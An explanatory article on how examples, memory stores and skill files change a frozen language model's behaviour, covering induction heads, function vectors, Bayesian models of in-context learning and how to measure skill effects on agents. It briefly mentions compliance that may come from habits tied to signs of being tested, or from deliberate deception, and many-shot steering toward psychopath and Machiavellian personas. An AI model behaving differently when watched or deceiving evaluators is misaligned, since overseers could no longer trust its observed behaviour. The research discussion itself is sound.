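# How examples, memory stores and skills change a language model's behaviour without changing its weights

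## What can change in a model whose weights stay fixed

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes what text is likely to come next. Training one takes a great deal of data and computing, and after the developer deploys it, users generally get the same model in the same state. Its behaviour still varies because each output depends on the input text as well as on the model's training. A shop whose customer-service model keeps making the same mistake can therefore try to correct it by adding text to the input, such as a couple of worked examples, a note saved from an earlier conversation or a file describing the procedure to follow.

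### The model as a fixed function

A model handles text as tokens, which are short strings of characters, often a word or part of a word. Its weights are numbers, billions of them in a large model, that are learned during training and stay fixed when someone uses the model. The context is all the text the model can read when it produces its next output. It includes instructions, the conversation so far (including the model's own replies), and any documents or tool results. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the context can hold.

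A frozen model is one whose weights nobody changes while it is in use. In mathematical terms it is a fixed function. A context goes in, and a probability for every possible next token comes out:

p(next token | context)

The bar means "given". A program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the context and runs the function again on the longer text, repeating this until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the original context plus the reply's earlier tokens. Since the pick usually involves chance, the same context can lead to different replies. Only the function's input changes during this process. *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on a system that rewrites its own procedure files, concludes that if the weights are fixed, all adaptation has to come from the input.

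Much of that input does not come from the user. An agent is a model that can use tools and work through a task in several steps. A program called a harness runs the agent's tools, manages its files and controls what enters its context. Whoever deploys the model puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, at the start of the context. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent Claude Code loads standing instructions, saved notes and short descriptions of the available skills before the user types anything.

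A session is one continuous run of a conversation or task. When it ends, the harness discards any context that has not been saved. Anthropic says that each new Claude Code session begins with a fresh context window. A very long session can also lose text before it ends. When the window is nearly full, the harness may perform compaction, which replaces the context with a shorter summary so the session can continue.

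### Three ways to correct a refund agent

Suppose a shop refunds only claims made within 30 days of delivery. Its customer-service agent can read the order records and issue refunds, and its system prompt tells it to be courteous and settle complaints quickly. The agent keeps refunding claims made after 40 or 50 days.

The shop's developer could start with few-shot examples, which are worked inputs and outputs that show the model what to do. She writes one in which a customer claims 12 days after delivery and the agent pays, and another in which a customer claims after 45 days and the agent declines but offers a repair. If she puts them in the system prompt, every session starts with them in context until she removes them. If a supervisor pasted them into a single conversation instead, they would last until that session ended or compaction replaced them with a summary. Neither example states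 the 30-day limit, and both would also fit a 20-day limit, so the agent could still wrongly decline a claim on day 25.

A memory store is a collection of text outside the model, which the agent or its harness writes to in some sessions and reads from in later ones. Suppose a supervisor spots a wrong refund and tells the agent. The agent saves a rule to offer a repair instead of a refund on claims made more than 30 days after delivery. The next day, another customer makes a claim 41 days after delivery. The harness searches the store, selects the saved rule and places it in the context, which is called retrieval. The rule stays in the store until someone edits or deletes it, but it affects only the sessions in which it reaches the context. For example, at the start of a session, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its index of saved notes, whichever comes first. The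 detailed notes stay on disk until the model opens them.

The third means is a skill, a folder that holds instructions for an agent in a SKILL.md file and sometimes includes scripts and reference files. For example, an employee who knows a shop's refund process can write down the steps: look up the delivery date, count the days since then, pay if there are 30 or fewer, otherwise decline and offer a repair, and pass the case to a colleague if the customer reports an injury. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), the agent's context at first contains only the name and description of each installed skill, and the agent reads the full instructions once a task seems to match. The folder remains after the session ends, and the shop can copy it to another agent. An AI system can also write skills, and the one in *Memento-Skills* revises its skill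 files after failed attempts.

For an agent with a store of notes or skills, *Memento-Skills* writes the resulting behaviour as a sum over the items c in the store M:

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) · p(a | s, c)

Here s is the current situation, a is an action the agent might take, μ is the probability that retrieval selects item c, and p is the frozen model's probability of taking the action once c is in its context. In an invented example, the agent refunds 80% of late claims without the rule in its context and 5% with it. Retrieval finds the rule 90% of the time and something irrelevant otherwise, so the agent refunds 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80% = 12.5% of late claims. If better retrieval finds the rule 99% of the time, the refund rate drops to 5.75% without any change to the model.

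The chance of a late refund does not drop to zero, because text in the context makes outputs more or less probable but guarantees none of them. Anthropic describes its instruction files and saved notes as context, not enforced configuration. For an action that must never happen, it recommends a hook, which is a command that the harness runs at a set point regardless of the model's output. The shop could likewise have the harness block refunds after day 30. Late refunds would stop, but the model would still try to issue them, so a count of refunds paid would not show whether the model's own behaviour had changed.

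### Changing the context and changing the weights

Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights. The shop would collect many refund conversations with the right replies. A training program would then compute which small change to each weight would make those replies more probable, make those changes, and repeat. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) write in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that fine-tuning typically requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task. The result is a different function, with different probabilities for refund claims and possibly for contexts unrelated to refunds.

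In-context learning happens when information or examples in a frozen model's context change its behaviour. Brown and colleagues used the word "learning" while leaving open whether a model picks up a new task from its examples or recognises one from its training. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use "in-weight learning" for learning that changes the weights. They argue that long-running agents will need both kinds, since a frozen model cannot adapt to fundamental shifts in its data or in what its users need.

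Test-time training is one of the methods that change a model's weights. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that updates one matrix in some of the model's layers after each chunk of text it processes. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024), the few-shot examples serve as training data for a weight update, whereas a frozen model only takes them as input.

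Removing the added text completely undoes a change made through the context alone. The function the model computes never changed, so the old context produces the old probabilities again. Undoing fine-tuning requires loading a saved copy of the earlier weights.

A correction has to be removed completely to end its effect, though. If the developer deletes the 30-day rule from the store in the middle of a session, the context still contains the copy that was already retrieved, along with the agent's earlier refusals, which can act as examples. The agent may also have saved a second note that repeats the rule. Because the weights stay fixed, the shop also has to supply the rule in every session. Without it, the agent will pay late claims as readily after a year of service as it did on the first day.

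### Facts, tasks, instructions and dispositions

The refund case is easy because the shop knows what it wants the agent to do and can write it down. Some changes people want in a model, such as a new disposition, are harder to put into a rule. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, including ones its author did not foresee. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually characterise a disposition by what a thing would do under certain conditions. Sugar, for example, is soluble even when dry, because it would dissolve in water.

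An agent that can state the shop's 30-day limit on claims when asked knows a fact. One that looks up the date, counts the days and sends the right reply performs a task. An agent that refuses claims after day 30, as its system prompt directs, obeys an instruction, which affects little beyond the cases its wording covers. Care with the shop's money would be a disposition. An agent with that disposition would also query a duplicate invoice from a supplier, or stop a customer from combining two discount codes that somebody forgot to make exclusive, even without instructions about invoices or codes.

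Correct refusals of late claims are therefore weak evidence of care. The agent might be following the rule, copying the form of an example, or turning down nearly every claim. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues more generally that the same compliant response can come from a stable grasp of the relevant value, a habit tied to signs of being tested, or deliberate deception, and that a sample of outputs cannot show which. Asking the agent about itself does not resolve this either, because what a model claims in a questionnaire may not match what it does, as *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) cautions.

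Dispositions can also fail to last. In persona drift, a model departs over a session from the manner or character that its developer trained it to keep or its deployer told it to keep. Researchers still disagree on whether language models have stable dispositions. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) disputes the evidence for them, while *EigenBench* (2025), a comparative measure of value alignment, attributed 79% of the variation in its scores to the persona assigned by the prompt and 21% to the model itself.

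### From GPT-3 to skill files

Before 2020, the usual way to get a language model to do a new task well was to fine-tune it. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, and tested it on more than two dozen datasets without fine-tuning. They gave it an instruction alone, one example, or as many examples as would fit in its window of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that GPT-3 had to answer without looking anything up, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last figure was competitive with the best fine-tuned models under the same conditions, though GPT-3 did poorly on some other datasets even with examples. By 2023, researchers were building agents that kept text from one task to the next. Park and colleagues gave theirs a memory stream, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025)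 describes as a store of written sentences that the agents consulted when they acted. In the same year, Wang and colleagues kept a library of readable code for reuse on later tasks. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 218 papers on agent memory from 2023 to 2025 and found that publication accelerated sharply in the final year. Anthropic introduced its skill format on 16 October 2025 and released it as an open standard, Agent Skills, that December. According to the standard's own site, a growing number of other companies' agent products have adopted it. Papers such as *Memento-Skills* followed in 2026, with agents that write and repair skill files themselves. Context windows also grew over these years, and several current Claude models accept one million tokens, nearly 500 times as many as GPT-3 did.

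## How text in the context alters a model's output

The examples that raised GPT-3's trivia score worked by changing its activations, which are the numbers a model computes from its weights and a particular input. Activations last only while the model is processing that input. Researchers have traced the effect of context at several scales, from a pair of components that copies a single token to formulas that describe a whole model's behaviour. The evidence is strongest for small models and artificial tasks.

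Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a typical layer, attention heads first move information between positions. For each token, a head computes how strongly to read from each earlier token and adds what it reads to the token's vector. A small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute the probability of each possible next token. Earlier text can therefore affect the next token only through the attention heads.

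### Copying what came next last time

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If token B came after token A earlier in the context, an induction head makes B more likely after the next A. Take an invented list of customers and the outcomes of their claims, and count each word as one token:

Korda refund Pell repair Korda

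The induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer. At every position, that earlier head adds the identity of the previous token to the current vector. The vector for "refund" then records that "Korda" came before it, and the vector for "repair" records that "Pell" did. At the final "Korda", the induction head, in a later layer, reads mostly from the position whose vector records a preceding "Korda". That position holds "refund", so the head copies "refund" forward and the model becomes more likely to write it next. The mechanism needs two layers because the vector for "refund" holds no information about "Korda" until the earlier head has run.

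The rule works for any tokens. Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by showing models random sequences of tokens twice, so that word patterns learned in training couldn't help predict the repeat. They also hypothesised that the same kind of head matches tokens that are merely similar, and that such heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tested whether induction heads drive in-context learning by measuring how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Across 34 transformers followed through training, most of this ability appeared in a short early period, when the induction heads also formed. Changing the architecture to alter when the heads could form also altered when the ability appeared. Switching the heads off in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. The paper describes its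 evidence as strong and causal for small models made only of attention layers, but it has only correlational evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

A later paper, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), reports the causal test on somewhat larger language models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights. When the output of every induction head was set to zero, the two smaller models predicted synthetic token sequences no better than chance, and the largest did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little difference. The synthetic sequences are still very different from ordinary text, where a token such as "New" can have several different successors within one document, so matching a single earlier token is often not enough to predict the next one.

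*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) examines how training produces induction heads in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. The model read a list of items, each followed by its label, and then had to give the label of one item that was repeated at the end. The paper proves that, in a simplified version of this model, training changes only 19 independent quantities, however large the model is. Three of these grew in experiments. One makes each label read from the item before it, another lets the final item find its label, and the third sends that label to the output. When the researchers let only these three change, the induction head formed slightly sooner. The time it took to form grew with the square of the context length, so a context twice as long would make it take roughly four times as long. The proof assumes that all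 weights start at zero and that the data are synthetic, so it is unclear how closely training on real text follows the same course.

### A vector that triggers a task

A model that reads "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:" produces "slow", which literal copying cannot explain because the word appears nowhere in the context. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for activations that represent the task itself.

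Todd and colleagues first gave a model many prompts made of word pairs with the same relation, such as opposites. They recorded each attention head's output at the last token and averaged it over the prompts. Then they shuffled the words between pairs to remove the relation, ran the model again and replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. If the right answer became more probable, that head carried information about the task. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, has 448 attention heads. Todd and colleagues kept the ten with the largest effect across tasks and, for each task, added up their average outputs to get what they call a function vector.

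They then added the vector to the model's activations about a third of the way through its layers. The figures below are average accuracies on six tasks, including opposites, capital cities and English-to-French translation.

| Model | Query alone | Query alone, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
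| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The test included only queries that the model had answered correctly after ten intact examples. The percentages therefore measure how much of the examples' effect the vector restored. On 34 further tasks, the vector alone gave 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2.

The vector also worked in text that didn't resemble a list of pairs. When a sentence stopped just before giving a word's meaning, GPT-J completed it with the word's opposite 1.5% of the time without the vector for opposites and 55.2% with it. Even when the text called for a synonym, the vector raised the rate of opposites from 2.4% to 52.7%. The vector had much less effect when added in the late layers, which suggests that it triggers a computation in the layers that follow rather than containing the answer.

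Hendel and colleagues reported a similar result in 2023. According to *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025), Hendel's team found that a transformer turns the examples in its context into a vector that encodes their rule, and that this vector can replace the examples when the model processes a new input. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) applied the method to newer models, using 100 heads from each of three Llama 3 models to build function vectors. Building a vector does not show how well it works.

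These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation, because inserting the vector changes the output. However, the tasks are simple, and most need an answer of only a word or so. The experiments do not show that a single vector could hold a procedure with several steps, such as the one for refunds.

### Examples as evidence

A developer also needs to know how many examples it takes to change a model's behaviour. One account treats the model as if it were weighing competing explanations of the text so far. Each example that fits one behaviour better than another shifts the odds between them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the shift:

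odds after = odds before × P(example | behaviour A) / P(example | behaviour B)

Suppose the odds that the shop's agent offers a repair instead of a refund on a late claim are 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%. Suppose also that an example of a declined late claim is twice as likely under the repair behaviour as under the refund behaviour, so each example doubles the odds. After five examples the odds are 32 to 100, a repair probability of 32/132, or 24%. After ten they are 1,024 to 100, or 91%. If ten contrary examples follow and each halves the odds, the odds return to 1 to 100.

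The probability follows an S-shaped curve as examples are added. Two examples would raise it only from 1% to about 4%, and someone who tested the agent on five late claims would probably see no change. Doubling the number of examples from five to ten has a large effect. The agent's own earlier replies would also count as examples, so a few wrongly paid claims early in a session would make the next wrong payment more likely.

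Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, compared real models with curves of this kind. They mainly used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion weights. They showed it up to 128 earlier exchanges whose answers all fitted one persona, then asked whether it would say a given statement. The personas were a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning. As the number of exchanges grew, the probability of an answer in character rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off.

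The shape matched the account, but the evidence accumulated more slowly than constant doubling would predict. For N examples, the researchers used the formula

log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the logarithm of the starting odds, γ sets the strength of the evidence and α is a discount. If α is 0, every example multiplies the odds by the same factor. If α lies between 0 and 1, each example adds less than the one before. Take 0.5 as an invented value for α, and let the first example double the odds as before. Ten examples then multiply the odds by about 9 instead of 1,024, and the agent offers a repair 8% of the time instead of 91%. Reaching even odds takes about 44 examples, compared with about 7 under constant doubling.

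The same formula covers activation steering, which changes a model's activations directly. Bigelow and colleagues averaged a model's activations over one set of texts, subtracted the average over a contrasting set, and added a multiple m of the difference while the model ran. This adds a·m to the log odds in their formula, where a measures how strongly the model responds, so steering acts like a change in the starting odds. In the invented case with a discount of 0.5, a vector that multiplied the odds by 10 would cut the number of examples needed for even odds from about 44 to about 11.

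The researchers fitted the four numbers a, b, γ and α to the model's average behaviour, then predicted the results for steering strengths they had left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities averaged 0.98 across the five personas. The correlation was 0.97 for the number of examples at which the persona became more likely than not.

The formula fitted the data closely, but the test was narrow. The held-out data came from the same personas, so forecasting a new behaviour would still require measuring it first. The researchers chose behaviours that the model rarely showed unprompted and could pick up within 128 examples. Each question had two possible answers, and the models had 7 to 9 billion weights. The formula fitted averages better than individual responses. Steering had no clear effect on one other small model, phi-4-mini-instruct. Every example agreed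 with the persona, so the experiment did not test whether ten contrary examples cancel ten matching ones. The simple odds rule also does not account for the order of the examples, which can matter in practice.

The formula describes a model's outputs but not how the network produces them, which Bigelow and colleagues list among the questions their work raises.

### The context as a temporary change of weights

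Dherin and colleagues proved algebraically that, for a given query, the context has the same effect on a transformer's output as a particular change to its weights.

Let a be the vector that the attention part passes on when the model reads the query alone, and let a′ be the vector it passes on when the context is there too. Let W be the first weight matrix in the MLP, which multiplies whatever vector it receives. With the context present, the MLP computes Wa′. The aim is to find a change ΔW that gives the same result from a:

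(W + ΔW)a = Wa′

Subtracting Wa from both sides leaves

ΔW a = W(a′ − a)

One solution is ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ/|a|². Here aᵀ is a written as a row, and |a|² is the sum of its squared entries, which equals aᵀa. Multiplying this ΔW by a produces the factor aᵀa/|a|² = 1 and leaves W(a′ − a), as required. Therefore

Wa′ = (W + W(a′ − a)aᵀ/|a|²) a

provided that a is not zero. Other changes to W would also satisfy the equation, and Dherin and colleagues showed that this one is the smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries.

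For example, let W = (2, 1), and suppose that for one query the context changes a = (1, 0) into a′ = (1, 1). The difference is (0, 1), and W times the difference is 1, so the formula gives an update of 1 × (1, 0) = (1, 0). The new weights (3, 1) applied to a give 3, the same as the old weights applied to a′.

Suppose another query with the same context has a = (0, 1) and, again, a′ = (1, 1). The difference is now (1, 0), W times the difference is 2, and the update is (0, 2). The new weights, (2, 3), applied to this a also give 3. With the first query's update, the weights would be (3, 1) and the result would be 1, the same as with the original weights. The update that reproduced the context's effect for the first query therefore does not change the output for the second.

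So the same context corresponds to a different weight change for each query, and the identity does not show that the model has stored a lasting change. Dherin and colleagues say that the hardware never carries out the update. Their equation holds even for a network with random, untrained weights, which has not learned to use examples.

Real transformers are more complicated because the attention output also bypasses the MLP and the layers rescale their vectors. Innocenti and Achour (2025) extended the result to every token position, to layers after the first and to a standard form of rescaling in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*. They checked it on a five-layer transformer trained to continue number sequences generated by linear functions. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues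 (2025) tested the result on two language models, Google's Gemma 3 and the open model Falcon. One test prompt asked for a one-sentence Martian weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. For each new token, they calculated weight changes to replace the prompt and everything written so far, removed that text and ran the altered model on what remained. With 32-bit arithmetic, the altered Gemma model chose the same tokens as the original did with the full context. With the less precise but commonly used 16-bit format, 87.5% of the tokens agreed, and a more stable version of the calculation brought this back to 100%.

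These tests confirm that the algebra holds in models people use. Goldwaser and colleagues caution that the tests do not show a transformer running any such learning algorithm. The updates depend on the exact text so far, so the researchers had to compute new ones for every token.

The comparison with learning has some substance in simpler cases. Suppose a model must predict y from x with the rule y = ωx, starting from ω₀. For a simplified form of attention, Dherin and colleagues chose the weights by hand so that reading examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) had the same effect as

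ω = ω₀ + η Σ (yᵢ − ω₀xᵢ)xᵢ

This is one step of gradient descent, the standard training method, which moves a weight in the direction that reduces the squared error. With ω₀ = 0, a step size η of 0.1 and the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6), the sum is 3 + 12 = 15 and ω becomes 1.5. The prediction for x = 4 rises from 0 to 6, halfway to the correct value of 12. Such a model can use a relation found only in its context. The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not whether training a language model produces them.

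A fixed weight change can sometimes approximate the effect of a context. Dherin and colleagues computed the exact updates for up to 100 queries and found the single change that best fitted them all. The more queries they used, the better this change worked on queries outside the set. They tested this only on a one-layer model of linear functions. Applying the change would also mean editing the weights, which is not possible when the model is frozen.

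### Do examples teach a task or select one?

When Brown and colleagues introduced GPT-3, they left open whether examples in the prompt teach a model something new or only help it retrieve abilities it already has. According to the history in Dherin and colleagues' paper, Reynolds and McDonell argued for retrieval in 2021, and Xie and colleagues later put that view in Bayesian terms. If this view is right, no number of examples will enable a model to carry out a procedure that its training has not prepared it for.

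Researchers have tested whether models learn a task from the examples in a prompt by randomizing the labels. Suppose a prompt contains ten customer reviews, each marked "positive" or "negative", followed by an unmarked review. If the model learned what the labels mean from the ten reviews, marking them at random should make its answer much less reliable. Min and colleagues found in 2022 that random labels did not dramatically reduce performance. Randomly labelled reviews still show that the task concerns reviews and that the answer should be one of two words, which may be enough for a model that can already judge reviews.

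Todd and colleagues' shuffled examples complicate that result. GPT-J scored 5.5% on a bare query and 39.1% after shuffled word pairs, so examples with the wrong answers still helped a lot. But the test used only queries that the model had answered correctly after ten intact examples, so shuffling lowered its score by about 61 percentage points. Llama 2's score fell by about 48. In a translation task, shuffled pairs can show that the answer is a French word without showing which one, whereas a model guessing between two labels will often be right by luck. How much the correct pairing matters probably depends on how much of the task the model can infer from the rest of the prompt.

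Flipping the labels is a harder test than randomising them. If the examples label every good review "negative" and every bad review "positive", a model that only recognises the usual task will still label good reviews "positive", while a model that follows the examples will reverse its answers. Wei and colleagues (2023) found that the outcome varied with model size, and larger models began to learn from the flipped labels.

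Bigelow and colleagues ran a related test with sentences from financial news. They reassigned the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" so that the model had to work out a new meaning for each. Much as with the personas, the model came to follow the new labelling as the number of examples grew. Their main model has only 8 billion weights, so the number of examples and the way a model was trained may matter as well as its size.

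Even when a model fully follows reversed labels in its examples, this does not settle whether examples teach a new task or only select one the model has already learned. Someone who thinks they only select can reply that the model already knew how to tell good news from bad and how to swap labels, and that the examples made this unlikely combination more probable. That reply fits the Bayesian formula, which can treat the reversed task as one with low starting odds. For the reply to be testable, its defenders would have to say in advance which combinations count as already learned, because otherwise they could describe any success as selection.

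Some of the disagreement disappears when the question is about a particular piece of knowledge. A model with induction heads can continue a random sequence it has never seen, so the sequence must come from the context, while the ability to copy it comes from training. Work by Raventós and colleagues suggests that the variety of tasks in training affects whether a model can learn new ones from examples. In the refund case, the shop's 30-day limit is new to the model, so it has to be in the context. The model can probably already subtract dates and decline a request politely, so the examples only have to prompt it to use those abilities.

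The label experiments also apply to mistakes in the shop's examples. If a developer accidentally marks several late claims as payable, a model that relies on what it learned about refund policies in training may ignore the error, while one that follows its examples closely will be more likely to pay late claims.

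## Measuring whether behaviour has changed

To find out whether adding the 30-day rule changed the agent's behaviour, a developer has to run the same claims with and without the rule and keep everything else the same. Comparing this week's late refunds with last week's is not enough. If the number fell, the rule may have worked, but it could also be that fewer customers claimed late, the company hosting the model updated it, or the agent happened to reply differently.

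### Running the same tasks twice

She starts with a set of test claims whose right answers she knows, spread over different days after delivery. The set should include some claims that the new text shouldn't affect, such as a valid claim on day 25. She then keeps the model version, the harness, the tools and the settings that control how randomly the program picks tokens the same. The computer can matter too. Microsoft (2026) warns developers that two colleagues running the same test on their own machines can get different scores because of factors that most tests ignore. The two conditions should also run over the same period. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) reused some earlier runs as its control and concedes that the hosted model could have changed in the meantime.

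The budget, meaning the limit on an agent's steps, tokens and time, needs to be fixed because added text often makes an agent do more work, and the extra work may help by itself. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, reviews an experiment by Hajimiri and colleagues in which the gains from augmenting a web agent often vanished once the plain agent could take 15 steps instead of 10. The plain agent also received trimmed descriptions of web pages, so the extra steps may not explain the whole result. A shop that only wants to know whether to install a skill can let each version run as it normally would and report the costs. If it wants to know whether the skill is a better use of money than longer runs, it has to cap both versions at the same cost.

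The condition without the text can also introduce errors. *Agent Skills Matter* (2026) left the skill installed and used the prompt to forbid the agent from opening it, which added an instruction that the other condition lacked. Removing the skill avoids that problem but also removes its name and description from the context, and Zhang points out that these can change behaviour even if the agent never opens the skill. Comparing runs with and without the skill installed therefore measures the whole effect of installing it.

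Each task needs several runs in each condition because results vary by chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on a set of software problems. A score based on one run per problem varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used, so a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

A few repeats are not enough to judge a text's effect on a single task. In an example of Zhang's, an agent succeeds half the time on every task, with or without the text, and runs three times in each condition. The probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes are 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. The two conditions tie with probability (1 + 9 + 9 + 1)/64 = 20/64, and the agent succeeds less often with the text in half of the remaining cases, or 22/64. About 34% of tasks would therefore appear to get worse with the text even though it has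 no effect, and testing more tasks would not lower that share.

### From task differences to a confidence interval

For each task, the developer subtracts the success rate without the text from the rate with it, then averages the differences. This keeps differences in task difficulty from being mistaken for an effect of the text. *EconSkills* (2026) tested web agents on 100 tasks involving economic data, with three runs of each. A matching skill raised success from 41.0% to 49.3%, a gain of 8.3 percentage points. Of the 300 pairs of runs, 46 succeeded only with the skill and 21 succeeded only without it. If the skill had no effect and the pairs were independent, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 0.0031.

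The pairs are not fully independent, however, because each task contributes three of them, and those three share the task's difficulty. The figure of 0.0031 may therefore make the result look more certain than it is. Even fifty runs of a claim from day 31 would tell the developer very little about a claim with a missing delivery date.

The bootstrap, a method of estimating uncertainty by resampling, can allow for this if it resamples whole tasks. A program draws N tasks at random from the original N, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the runs of every task it draws and recomputes the average gain, using the same sample of tasks for both conditions. It repeats this perhaps 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval.

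Suppose the text raises success by 40 points on one of four tasks and has no effect on the others, so the average gain is 10 points. A draw of four tasks with replacement misses the improved task with probability (3/4)⁴, about 32%, and the average gain is then zero. In about 5% of draws, the improved task appears three or four times, which makes the average gain 30 or 40 points. The 95% interval runs from 0 to 30 points. More repeats would not narrow it, because the uncertainty comes from having only four tasks.

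### Placebo text

A reliable gain may not come from the content of the added text, because any addition lengthens the context and may change how the model works. To test for this, researchers can use a placebo, which is a text of the same length that is irrelevant to the task, such as a parcel-packing procedure for an agent that handles refunds. If the agent improves just as much with the placebo, the refund procedure's content probably did not cause the gain.

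A placebo condition can also help explain why performance fell. In *SkillCenter*, Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models programming and data tasks with no skill, with three skills retrieved by keyword search, or with three irrelevant skills of matched length as a placebo. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 87% of the tasks with no skill, 83% with the retrieved skills and 84% with the placebo. The irrelevant skills lowered the score almost as much as the retrieved ones, so most of the drop seems to come from the extra text rather than from bad advice in the retrieved skills.

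The same researchers wrote 18 tasks about details found only in particular research skills, such as the exact dose of a reagent. Four models solved none of the tasks unaided or with the placebo, but solved between 61% and 78% with the right skill in context, so the content clearly mattered here. In both experiments the models answered in a single reply, so the results don't establish how an agent working through many steps would do.

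Two texts of the same length can still differ in other ways. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) compares rewrites of the same skills and still lists length, order, terminology and formatting as possible causes of any difference in results. The shop's developer can test the rule more directly by changing 30 days to 20 in a test copy and checking whether the agent starts to decline claims made on day 25.

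### When the agent has to find the right text

If a person selects the skill for each test task, the agent skips a step at which it could fail in ordinary use, so the result is an upper bound on what the agent can be expected to achieve alone with the same skills. In Sha and colleagues' test of 18 tasks, the library contained the right skill, but the keyword search checked only titles and returned unrelated skills, and all four models scored 0%.

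A larger library can also reduce the benefit of useful skills. Zhang describes a study by Song and Wei that began with skills that had each raised a model's pass rate by at least 4 percentage points. When the researchers enlarged the set to 202 skills, the pass rate fell by 21 points. Part of the fall may be an artefact, because skills chosen for a good result tend to do less well on the next measurement. The version Zhang examined does not state whether the researchers used separate runs to choose the helpful skills and to measure the fall.

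The main comparison of runs with and without a skill should include every run, even those in which the agent never opened the skill. The rate at which the agent opened it should be reported separately. Zhang shows how counting only the runs in which the skill was opened can mislead, using the example of a useless skill and an agent that succeeds half the time. If the agent happens to open the skill only in runs that succeed, those runs have a 100% success rate. Independent runs of the same tasks without the skill succeed 50% of the time, so the skill appears to add 50 points.

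### Keeping memory out of the comparison

During the first trial of a claim, the agent may save a note in memory about how it should have handled the case. If the agent can read that note during the second trial, that trial is no longer a repeat of the first, and any improvement could come from the note instead of the skill under test.

*SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is designed to separate these effects. It runs every task with no skill, with a skill chosen by a person, and with a library from which the agent must choose, and it repeats each condition with memory off and on. It also runs each of its 11 models in all four harnesses (Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Ginkley). If each model ran only in its own company's harness, a difference in scores could come from either the model or the harness.

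With memory off, every run gets a new session, a new working folder and its own memory space. Runs share no history or cache, and no run's output enters the context of a later one. The researchers block internet access except for the model's own connection and any outside service the task needs. All harnesses get equivalent tools, because a harness with better built-in tools might seem to gain less from skills. If a network fault or a crashed test machine interrupts a run, the researchers repeat or flag the run and do not count it as the agent's failure.

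With four tasks and three repeats, the plan requires 4 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 288 runs per model, or 3,168 for the pool. Dong and colleagues have published the design but no results. The design is a good template for a clean experiment, though four tasks will leave wide uncertainty and there is no placebo condition. The text of the contributed skills is private, so outsiders cannot check it for leaked answers. The corresponding author works for BraneMatrix AI, the company that makes Ginkley.

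Sometimes the developer wants to measure what memory carries over. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested a bank agent four times on each of 97 tasks and let it keep its notes between trials. Each condition had its own memory store, and every task ran once before any task ran again. All three work for the company whose memory system they tested.

### What to calculate

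The plain difference in success rates is the easiest result to understand, but it can be hard to compare between agents that start at different levels. Normalised gain divides the difference by the room left for improvement:

g = (with − without)/(1 − without)

For *EconSkills*, the normalised gain is (0.493 − 0.410)/(1 − 0.410) = 0.14, so the skill closed 14% of the gap to a perfect score. The measure becomes erratic near the top of the scale, where a drop from 95% to 90% gives a value of −1.

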